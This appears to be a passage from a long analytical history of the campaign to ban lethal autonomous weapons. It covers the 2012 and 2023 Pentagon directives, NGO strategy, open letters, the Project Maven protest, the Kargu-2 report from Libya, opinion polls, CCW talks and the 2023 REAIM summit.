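The US Department of Defense issued its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, but must have started drafting it earlier. The directive sets testing standards for hardware and software and gives separate duties to ten sets of officials and commanders, which is too much to write and clear in two days as a reply. Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on the revised version of January 2023. In his 2018 talk he said he had worked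 on the subject for about ten years, starting at the Pentagon. He did not say when drafting began, but the newest of the directive's eight references dates from 26 September 2012, so officials were still working on the text that autumn.

A smaller effect is still possible. Article 36 had been calling for a ban since March, and officials may have hurried the signature after hearing that a larger organisation was preparing a report. No public drafts or minutes show that they did. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from April 2013, mentions the two days between the report and the signature but does not claim credit.

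The directive does not explain why the department acted when it did, but its contents suggest a practical motive. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. The possible causes it lists, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* quotes, include human error, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. One clause forbids designs that would let semi-autonomous drones choose new targets after losing contact with their operators. Scharre discussed this problem in his talk. If an enemy jams the link to a drone, the drone can only do what it has already been programmed to do. Such questions had become more pressing as drones improved, and they probably explain the directive better than anything campaigners did.

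Under the directive, three kinds of weapon can go through the ordinary approval process:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected.
2. Autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks under human supervision, as long as they do not select people as targets.
3. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

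Any other use needs approval from two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive all the conditions for approval except the legal review.

Readers disagreed about what the directive did. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers, while others saw a procedure for approving them. Within days, *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, pointed out that the key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", left a lot open to interpretation. The confusion persisted. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel responsible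 for counter-drone requirements who wrongly said in 2021 that the policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision cycle. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Scharre said that the directive lays out a process for reviewing weapons but does not answer the overarching policy question.

The directive came five months before the campaign's public launch. Human Rights Watch called it the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The campaign cited the directive favourably in April 2013 because the Pentagon was now taking seriously a problem that disarmament groups had recently thought too fanciful to work on.

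### Why campaigners chose this weapon

Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, asked why campaigners take up some weapons but not comparable ones. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which states had banned after campaigns, with depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons, which had attracted no serious campaign. The amount of harm does not explain the difference. Landmines had injured many civilians, but blinding lasers had injured almost nobody. Of the two weapons without a serious campaign, autonomous weapons had no known victims, but critics said depleted uranium was damaging the health of thousands of people in war zones. Committed advocates were not enough to start a serious campaign either, as Sharkey and his colleagues had found.

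Carpenter argues that a few highly connected organisations decide which issues campaigners take up. In disarmament these are mainly the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, which have staff, money and access to diplomats. If one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups see this as a sign that the work is worthwhile and join in. If both decline, the issue does not spread beyond whoever first raised it.

Her article appeared before the campaign existed, so later events are a fair test of it. Human Rights Watch acted in 2012, and in Carpenter's account nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee within a month of its report. Thirty NGOs attended the conference in London the next April, and 29 organisations had signed up by mid-May. The report alone cannot have drawn in the first members, because seven of them had agreed to work together two days before it came out. Human Rights Watch's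 earlier, private decision to act may have drawn them in.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that the large organisations were leading. They studied six campaigns, on landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in towns and cities, and killer robots. For each, they took the official list of partners, mapped the links between the partners' websites and calculated how central each organisation was. They then interviewed staff at the most central organisations, asked them who else mattered, and followed individual careers through LinkedIn and Facebook profiles.

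Many of the people behind the killer robots campaign had worked on earlier weapons campaigns. Seven of the eight organisations on its original steering committee had worked closely on landmines or, like Article 36, were led by people who had. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on landmines, cluster munitions and small arms. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen conclude that campaigns begin when experienced campaigners have time for them, and that an issue's "ripeness", its growing political prominence, matters less. Active work on cluster munitions wound down after the treaty banning them took effect in August 2010. Two leading campaigners against those weapons, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, then set up Article 36 because they could not find an employer that would let them work on any weapon they thought needed attention. Moyes had been interested in autonomous weapons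 since 2008.

They also point to competition. An organisation that joins late has to accept goals that others have set, so once Article 36 had called for a ban, Human Rights Watch had a reason to hurry. They see the demand for a ban as further evidence. "We don't do arms control", Wareham told them in 2017. "What we do is humanitarian disarmament." The campaigners had already won two bans on humanitarian grounds, so seeking another suited them better than regulation, which would have meant the kind of technical arguments about degrees of autonomy that suited the roboticists.

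This second argument is uncertain, because Carpenter writes that the roboticists called for a ban too. If she is right, the professionals did not need to impose one. The dates are also ambiguous, because Human Rights Watch had included the subject in a planning memo five months before Article 36 spoke out. Competition may only have sped up a project already under way.

A larger problem with the idea of freed resources is that campaigns on nuclear weapons and explosive weapons were both running when the killer robots campaign began. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told the researchers that three campaigns at once had caused "a scarcity of resources". The researchers explain that competition can make organisations start too early. But if campaigns can begin either when people are free or when they are busy but worried about rivals, the theory can fit almost any starting date.

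Their sample includes only campaigns that got started, so it cannot show how often free time and rivalry fail to produce one. Carpenter's comparison covers only four weapons but includes cases in which no campaign started. Links between websites are also a rough measure of influence. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had the highest centrality score in the killer robots network, but its disarmament website mentioned "killer robots" only 28 times, compared with 228 mentions of negotiations on a nuclear ban.

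The two accounts are more compatible than their disagreement suggests. As Carpenter would expect, Article 36's call in March 2012 produced no coalition until Human Rights Watch was ready eight months later. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen do more to explain why Human Rights Watch changed its mind. They also reread Kellenberger's speech, which Carpenter treats as a turning point, and found little urgency in it. Kellenberger noted that nobody had yet weaponised autonomous systems and said that they might even reduce civilian casualties.

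Neither account covers the Pentagon, which was working on the same subject at the same time for its own reasons. Progress in military robotics may have encouraged both efforts. By then the US Navy had an experimental jet, the X-47B, designed to land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, and people inside and outside government could see that such machines might lead to autonomous weapons.

### Drone strikes and science fiction

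American drone strikes were controversial in these years and had many victims, but campaigners focused on autonomous weapons, which most people had never heard of. They did so even though drones, as Carpenter notes, had "widespread resonance in the public eye". *Losing Humanity* put remote-controlled drones in a separate category because a human operator gives the command to fire. In April 2012 Human Rights Watch had called for the CIA to hand its drone strikes over to the military, a demand that concerned accountability rather than the aircraft themselves. Drones probably made robotic warfare easier to imagine, but none of these accounts identifies a strike that moved an organisation or a government to act on autonomy.

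Science fiction at first gave large organisations a reason to dismiss the issue. Opponents of a ban later accused campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten people. Public opinion had some legal weight because the laws of war appeal to "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Carpenter's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, published by openDemocracy, reports her YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons. Support for a ban campaign did not change when the question used the phrase "killer robots", although Carpenter thought the phrase did affect press coverage.

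Kevin Young and Carpenter then tested the influence of films directly, and summarised the results for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that films would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. The order made no significant difference to their views overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first.

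With about 500 people in each half and opinion fairly evenly divided, a gap of less than about six percentage points would not normally be statistically significant. The result makes a very large effect on the public unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. The finding about science fiction fans is harder to interpret because nobody assigned them to watch the films. People who already worry about machines may enjoy stories about them.

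Public opposition also depends on what people hear about the weapons' usefulness. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support rose when a survey presented the weapons as more necessary. None of these surveys measured the views of the diplomats and officials who would decide whether to hold talks.

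### The decision of November 2013

The CCW's mandate provided for a meeting of a few days in 2014, followed by a report from the chair. Carpenter, writing for Duck of Minerva a week after the vote, called this an important victory for the campaign. Neither Russia nor the United States blocked the decision, which she took as a sign of how prominent the issue had become. In a 2015 post on the same site, she again credited a "savvy and well-organized network" of disarmament NGOs with getting the issue on the agenda.

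The campaign seems to be the main reason the CCW took up autonomous weapons when it did. The treaty's annual meeting determined the date, but the previous year's meeting had produced no such mandate. The weapons had no known victims, there had been no accident, and no other outside event between the two meetings explains the change.

But the great powers' consent may be weaker evidence of the issue's prominence than Carpenter thought. Agreeing to talk for a few days was a small commitment, and the consensus rule let each of them veto any outcome. The United States also had a policy to promote. Just after the directive came out, Opinio Juris' *DOD Directive on "Autonomy in Weapons Systems"* (2012) had predicted that other countries would follow the American approach of reviewing weapons case by case instead of banning them. A reader who commented on Carpenter's post expected American diplomats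 to offer "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the international standard, and thought it would be better for the talks to fail than to adopt it.

No government played the role for the campaign that Canada had played on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. The campaign also lacked the kind of evidence that had worked best for those earlier efforts. Boillot told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that much of the earlier work had been bringing victims' experiences into the debate, which campaigners could not do with weapons that nobody had used.

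## Expert warnings, staff protest and the first reported uses, 2014 to 2021

The CCW held its first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Over the next seven years, well-known scientists warned against the weapons, Google employees protested against their company's work for the Pentagon, and a UN report described what may have been the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. Campaigners hoped governments would agree to negotiate a treaty by December 2021, when the CCW was due to hold a review conference.

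### Two open letters and a film

On 28 July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. It called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 others had already signed. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had helped to organise the letter. A later copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives totals of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

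Human Rights Watch had argued mainly from the laws of war. The researchers, who knew the technology, warned of an arms race and of weapons suited to assassination and to killing a particular ethnic group. But the UN talks were already under way. The organisers' press release, Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), notes that the letter followed a CCW meeting in April, the second of three informal meetings. The third, in April 2016, recommended that the review conference that December consider setting up a GGE, and the conference set one up.

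No accident prompted that decision. Two months earlier, the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* could cite only precursor systems and technology demonstrators. The letter may have made it harder for governments to let the talks lapse. But it is also normal for a treaty body to hold a few exploratory meetings and then make a decision at a scheduled conference.

In August 2017 the leaders of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the CCW to warn of an arms race. They began by welcoming the creation of the GGE, so their letter cannot have prompted it. They also regretted that the UN had cancelled the group's first meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. When the GGE met that November, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made with Russell's advice. Millions of people watched the film,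 in which swarms of palm-sized drones recognise the faces of politicians and students and kill them.

*When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) lists the governments that joined the call for a ban and the year each did so, which offers one way to test the influence of these warnings.

| Year | Governments newly calling for a ban | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | Campaign's public launch |
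| 2014 | 4 | First informal CCW meeting |
| 2015 | 4 | Researchers' letter (July) |
| 2016 | 10 | CCW review conference (December) |
| 2017 | 3 | Company leaders' letter (August), *Slaughterbots* (November) |
| 2018 | 5 | Google protest (spring) |
| 2019 | 2 | CCW guiding principles (November) |

More governments joined the list in 2016 than in any other year, after the researchers' letter but before the second letter and the film. Nine of that year's ten were Latin American, which looks more like diplomats coordinating before a review conference than a response to a worldwide appeal. The best-known signatories lived mostly in the United States and Europe, where governments had the most reason to listen to them, yet by 2020 Austria was the only EU member on the list. The table omits China, which made a narrower proposal in 2018. According to Human Rights Watch, China wanted to ban the use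 of the weapons but not their development or production, in which it was among the most advanced countries.

Other politicians expressed concern without going that far. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told *Wired* in 2018 that he was "dead against" autonomous weapons. German coalition agreements had called for a ban since 2013, two years before the letter, but Germany never joined the countries demanding one at the CCW.

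The GGE drew up ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. Under the principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They contain neither a ban nor the phrase "meaningful human control", so the researchers did not get what they had asked for. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes the GGE's mandate as weak throughout, because the parties repeatedly told it to discuss and report but never to prepare negotiations. The letters and the film clearly raised attention, but their part in the GGE's creation and its principles is much harder to establish.

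### Google and Project Maven

The protest at Google concerned Project Maven, an early decision support system. The Pentagon had started the project in April 2017 to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, which analysts otherwise had to search by eye. Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

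At first Google defended the project as non-offensive. In June it told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles for the company's AI work, which ruled out weapons but allowed other work for armed forces. The protest is by far the most likely reason for this change, since Google reversed its position within weeks and nothing else had happened to the project. Other technology companies also made promises. Solovyeva and Hynek count 247 organisations, including DeepMind, and 3,253 individuals who have pledged since 2018 not to help make lethal autonomous weapons or support their use.

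The effect on the armed forces was smaller. Maven continued with other contractors, and American forces used a much larger version of it in the 2026 war on Iran. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to work on weapons.

The Pentagon published its own principles in February 2020, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", for example, means that people must be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group of technology executives and academics, wrote the text and approved a draft in October 2019 after about 15 months of work.

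The timing suggests that the protest may have prompted the principles, but the board's own account gives little support for this. The board says that the department's leaders asked for principles in 2018, and argues that discussion of such norms should come before an incident. It does not mention Google in either point. The request could have been a reaction to the protest or part of the department's wider preparations for using AI, which included a new joint AI centre in June 2018 and a strategy published in February 2019. The date of the request would help to decide between these explanations, because a request made before April could not have been a reaction to the protest.

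Even so, the protest probably influenced how the board worked. The Pentagon needed engineers from the companies where staff were protesting, and the board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been executive chairman of Google. The board held public listening sessions at universities, including Stanford in Silicon Valley, and consulted more than a hundred experts. It would have had less need to do this in public if it had only wanted to give officers technical guidance.

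The principles fall somewhere between an agreed text and a binding rule. The defence secretary made them department policy, but they banned no weapon and did not stop Maven. Their wording is also broad. The first principle, for instance, requires staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which resembles wording that had already confused readers of the 2012 directive.

### Drones in Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya

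In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both sides claimed. Azerbaijan's Turkish-made drones destroyed tanks, artillery and air defences. It also used Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. Azerbaijan released video of many of the drone strikes, which people around the world could watch. The videos did not show how much autonomy the weapons had, but remote crews chose the targets for the Turkish drones. For many armed forces the obvious lesson was to buy drones and better defences against them, which gave governments reasons both to want new limits and to resist them.

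The Libyan case seemed to give campaigners the real-world example they had lacked. In March 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting a year earlier, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it listed included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge into its target. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon system and wrote that such systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Journalists noticed the passage in May 2021, and some wrote about "Terminator-style" weapons that hunted people down.

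STM, the Turkish manufacturer, denied that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously and insisted that a human stays in the loop during its strikes. The panel described how the weapons had been programmed but did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed without an operator's command. A drone that can attack after losing its radio link may still have been under remote control when it attacked. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that outsiders can rarely verify afterwards which mode a weapon was in, and that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to win customers or play it down to avoid criticism. Bode (2023) observes that the incident was widely portrayed as the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle despite this ambiguity.

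The doubt and the delay in reporting weakened the Kargu-2 case as a focusing event. The fighting was in March 2020, the panel reported a year later, and press coverage came two months after that. Even then the cause was in dispute and nobody could name a victim. The likely targets were retreating soldiers, who attract less public sympathy than civilians. Governments that wanted a treaty had no photograph or survivor to present to the CCW, and their opponents could say that nothing had been proved.

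The panel's purpose also limited what it could contribute. It was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so it mainly needed to establish how Turkish weapons had reached Libya, not whether the Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets. The incident drew attention, but there is little sign that it changed any major military power's position at the review conference seven months later.

### The review conference of December 2021

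The CCW's parties had planned 20 days of GGE meetings for 2020 and 2021 so that the group could make recommendations to the conference. The pandemic disrupted the plan, and in November 2020 the parties failed to agree on a programme of work for 2021. The following August, Human Rights Watch (2021) still described the conference as the deadline for action.

In a paper that December, Human Rights Watch (2021) asked governments to agree on a mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol or, if that failed, to commit to negotiations elsewhere. Governments agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons but disagreed about whether those laws are sufficient. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. The conference ended with neither a treaty mandate nor a code. It gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals, with decisions again made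 by consensus.

*Fortune* magazine wrote that the world had just wasted a major opportunity. Carpenter disagreed in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared*, published in *World Politics Review*. She argued that campaigners had never needed to persuade the states with a veto. They used CCW meetings to get to know diplomats, hear the opposing arguments and recruit sympathetic governments, which could later negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In her view, ten years of talks had given the CCW "a chance to fail", and its failure would also embarrass the states that had blocked progress.

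Her comparison with earlier campaigns complicates this argument. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference, but the campaign against autonomous weapons had now been through two. Carpenter blames the speculative nature of the harm, disputes about what was wrong with the weapons, and the pandemic, which stopped the conversations in corridors and cafés where much of the persuasion takes place. But the pandemic cannot explain why campaigners stayed after 2016. She also predicted that governments would next meet about a treaty somewhere other than Geneva. The GGE met in Geneva again in March 2022, and no government had yet offered to host a separate treaty process.

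### Copying landmines and lasers

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, had offered an explanation a year and a half before the conference. They compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines and concluded that it had copied the earlier campaigns' argument that the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, their demand for a ban, and their plan to begin in the CCW and leave if necessary.

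They think the first two suit autonomous weapons badly. People can recognise, photograph and count landmines, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off, so an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic injury, unlike a mine, which takes off a leg, or a laser, which blinds. The legal argument may also weaken over time. If campaigners call the machines unlawful because they confuse civilians with soldiers, better sensors could remove the objection. The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also lets opponents dismiss the weapons as science fiction.

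Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners argue from human dignity, an objection that better sensors would not remove, and call for a duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on a category that nobody can define. They also advise against leaving the CCW, because too few governments were ready to follow. They estimate that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states before others join in large numbers. That would be roughly 64 of the UN's 193 members, and the campaign had 30. They suggest that the CCW could decide by majority, since its consensus rule is a tradition that the treaty does not require.

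Rosert and Sauer's analysis of the weapon is more convincing than their advice on numbers. They report that only 25 states supported the declaration on cluster munitions at the CCW in 2006. Yet 107 states adopted a treaty 18 months later. The 25 included several European middle powers, and Norway was ready to lead them. The main thing missing in 2021 may therefore have been a government ready to lead, as Norway's was. Introducing voting in the CCW would also be difficult, because the states that benefit from the consensus rule would have to let the others abandon it.

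Some evidence also counts against strategy as the main cause. The campaign was already asking for a positive duty of human control in 2019, and the GGE had moved from defining a category of weapons to discussing the human role. Neither change had produced a mandate by the end of 2021. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot show how much each part of a strategy matters. With two successful campaigns and one unfinished one, it also cannot distinguish the effect of a poor strategy from the effect of powerful armies wanting to keep a weapon.

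### Too many voices

Solovyeva and Hynek think the campaign frightened people too much. They call this "over-securitisation", meaning that advocates make a problem appear more urgent than a debate among experts would justify. In their account, this happened because so many scientists, officials, charities and journalists joined the cause that nobody controlled the message, and because supporters tied autonomous weapons to other fears, such as weapons of mass destruction, racist algorithms and the killer robots of the *Terminator* films.

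Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons contradicted one another on basic points. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote in 2021 that killer robots did not yet exist, while another website supporting a ban insisted that they were already here. Some groups' definitions covered any weapon that selects and attacks a target, including one that only hits radars, while others covered only attacks on people. Supporters also disagreed about whether an autonomous weapon must contain AI. Opponents of a ban used this confusion. Russia told the UN Group of Governmental Experts in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the discussion, and China asked in 2018 for a clear definition before anything else. In 2020 Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, mocked activists for building their message around Skynet, the computer system that tries to destroy humanity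 in the Terminator films.

The campaigners had tried to prevent this. In 2013 one of their earliest statements quoted Noel Sharkey as saying that killer robots were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, also rejected the comparison. Russell said he had tried to stop journalists from using the picture with every article and had "failed miserably". Newspapers chose their own illustrations, but the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" made such pictures predictable.

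Solovyeva and Hynek show that governments used the confusion, but not that it changed any government's position. They selected their quotations as illustrations, and they do not compare governments that heard a more careful message with governments that heard a more frightening one. The United States also argued that automated targeting might hit military objectives more accurately and endanger fewer civilians, which it could have argued even if the campaign had been consistent.

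The two critiques also lead to different advice. Rosert and Sauer favour the argument from dignity partly because they expect the public to react to it "viscerally". Solovyeva and Hynek want a calmer discussion among experts and a less ambitious goal.

### What the polls measured

Campaigners could answer that the public agreed with them. In three online surveys, the market research company Ipsos asked people whether they opposed using lethal autonomous weapons.

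| Survey | Countries | Opposed | In favour or not opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| December 2020 | 28 | 62% | 21% | 17% |

Wareham said in Human Rights Watch (2019) that public sentiment was "hardening", and after the third survey that it "has not diminished". The second comment fits the figures better. Ipsos added countries each time, so part of the rise in opposition from 56 to 61 percent may come from the different mix. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, opposition grew between 2018 and 2020 in 13 of the 26 countries that appeared in both surveys, which is about what random variation would produce if opinion had stayed the same.

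The 2020 survey covered nearly 19,000 people. Human Rights Watch reports that the samples represented the general population in 18 of the 28 countries, and a richer, better-connected part of it in the others. Opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76 percent. Among opponents, 66 percent objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 percent that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 percent that they might fail technically. The moral objection was the most common, which supports Rosert and Sauer's view that the moral argument is the campaign's best one.

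But public opposition did not determine what governments did. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States refused to support treaty negotiations. Amnesty International USA contrasted this with the following month's survey, in which 59 percent of Russians, 52 percent of Americans and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed the weapons. The South Korean government took the same position as the American one, although its public was much more opposed. Such a survey shows which side people take, but gives little idea of whether they would change their vote over the issue.

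People's answers to surveys about autonomous weapons may also depend on the situation described, as Horowitz had found. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* cautions that many experiments describe attacks on terrorists, which may inflate approval.

### Which governments wanted a ban

In his master's thesis, *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'*, the political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf (2018) estimated governments' preferences from the content of their statements at the Human Rights Council, the General Assembly's First Committee and the CCW. He then applied the median voter theorem, which predicts that if governments can be ordered from those that want no rule to those that want a complete ban, and a majority decides, the middle government's position will win. He concluded that the most likely outcome was a moderate compromise, such as a moratorium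 or a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves the details for later.

But the CCW decides by consensus, not by majority. Suppose the strongest rules that five governments would accept have strengths of 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10. A rule of strength 5 would pass by majority vote, with three in favor, but under consensus the government at 0 would block every rule. So even if the thesis estimated the governments' preferences correctly, it may have predicted a stronger result than the CCW could deliver.

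Rosendorf's 2021 statistical article, *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots*, treats preventive arms control as a response to military innovation that governments expect. In a concluding passage reproduced by Altmetric, Rosendorf stresses an asymmetry in preferences and expects it to be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in the most relevant countries, including Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. These are the same four governments that refused negotiations in 2018. The 30 states in favour of a ban fit this pattern, since few of them apart from China had major programmes to give up.

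The military interests of the governments that could block a mandate explain the 2021 result more simply than the campaign's choice of words does. The letters, the protest and the report from Libya did not change those interests. The following year, Human Rights Watch (2022) called for a separate process that the four governments could not block, with a clear deadline and majority votes on both procedure and substance.

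## The war in Ukraine, ChatGPT and the new rules of 2023

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, two months after the CCW's review conference had failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it soon had millions of users. Several official steps on military AI followed early in 2023. The Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons on 25 January. The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February, and 57 governments endorsed a "Call to Action" there. On the summit's second day, the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

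The sequence makes ChatGPT look like the cause, but officials had begun much of this work months before its release.

### When the work began

| Text or meeting | Earliest public sign of work | Published or held | Could ChatGPT have started it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised US directive | 17 May 2022, when an official discussed an update | 25 January 2023 | No |
| First REAIM summit | 20 September 2022, when the Dutch government called for proposals | 15–16 February 2023 | No |
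| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023, when the press reported a draft, though the Dutch had wanted agreements since September | 16 February 2023 | Not the aim, but possibly some of the wording |
| US Political Declaration | None before publication, though the US made related proposals in 2021 and March 2022 | 16 February 2023 | Unlikely, but the public record does not exclude it |

The directive's timetable came from the Pentagon's own rules. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had studied public attitudes to autonomous weapons, joined the department in April 2022 to run a new office for emerging technologies. On 17 May he told a symposium that it was "an opportune time" to revisit the directive, as Air Force Times (2022) reported. Directives need review every ten years, he explained in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). A week later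 he told Breaking Defense that a revised version should come out that year. The resulting article, *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon* (2022), attributed the update to the ten-year standard rather than to any approaching breakthrough in technology. Human Rights Watch (2023) traced that standard to a Pentagon instruction that the department should update or cancel each directive within ten years of publication. The 2012 directive turned ten on 21 November 2022, nine days before ChatGPT appeared.

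Horowitz was describing the revision in public six months before the ten-year term ended in late 2022. A later account in Lawfare, a website on national security law, blurs this order by saying that the Pentagon decided on the update when the term ended, which is just late enough for ChatGPT to have played a part.

Officials gave several reasons for the new version when it came out. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cites changes in the department, changes in the world and the requirement to reissue directives on time. The deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, also mentioned "dramatic advances in technology happening all around us", which many readers in January 2023 would have taken to mean ChatGPT. Horowitz told reporters more bluntly that the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", according to Breaking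 Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). In DefenseScoop's *No, ChatGPT didn’t write DOD’s latest autonomous weapons policy*, he joked that the chatbot had written any part that readers found unclear.

The deadline explains why the Pentagon acted, but not what it changed. In 2017 officials had reissued the directive for another five years without substantive changes, as Human Rights Watch notes, and they could have done much the same again. At a January 2024 event recorded in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz explained why they revised it instead. People outside the department suspected it of building "killer robots in the basement", he said, while some people inside thought the directive banned autonomous weapons. He called the revision "mostly a good governance move". The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive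 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has a flow chart for working out which weapons need senior approval, and it sets up a permanent working group to advise on the reviews. The AI policies it incorporates are the five ethical principles of 2020 and an implementation plan from June 2022, which both predate ChatGPT. No drafts are public, so edits in December can't be ruled out, but ChatGPT isn't needed to explain anything in the text.

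The revision also did little to restrain the armed forces. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give project managers a green light, since they now knew which criteria they had to satisfy. The existing exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons was also widened to cover those that protect uncrewed vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. The army could fit it with an autonomous cannon for self-defence without asking senior officials, and if it wandered near enemy tanks it could fire on them, even though tanks usually have people inside.

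Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive's new requirement to design weapons so that they attack only within an intended area, but criticised the drafters for deleting several references to "control", a word American diplomats had objected to in Geneva. The directive binds the US armed forces, but evidence that it has changed their practice is hard to find. Horowitz confirmed in May 2022 that no weapon had yet triggered the full review, and in January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had done so since.

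### The summit in The Hague

The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the summit at the UN General Assembly about ten weeks before ChatGPT's release. He argued that armed forces were adopting AI quickly and that governments would regret it later if they did not reach agreements now (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence*, 2022). He did not mention an accident, an attack or the war in Ukraine. On 20 September, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) issued a call for proposals that covered weapons as well as data analysis and command systems, which fall outside the remit of the CCW's expert group.

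Two details about the REAIM summit could be mistaken for effects of ChatGPT. Registration opened on 1 December, the day after ChatGPT's release (Government of the Netherlands, *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023*, 2022). The promotional video on the Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* page opens with manufacturing robots, self-driving cars and chatbots, but the government published it on 20 September, when chatbots were mostly used for customer service (Government of the Netherlands, 2022).

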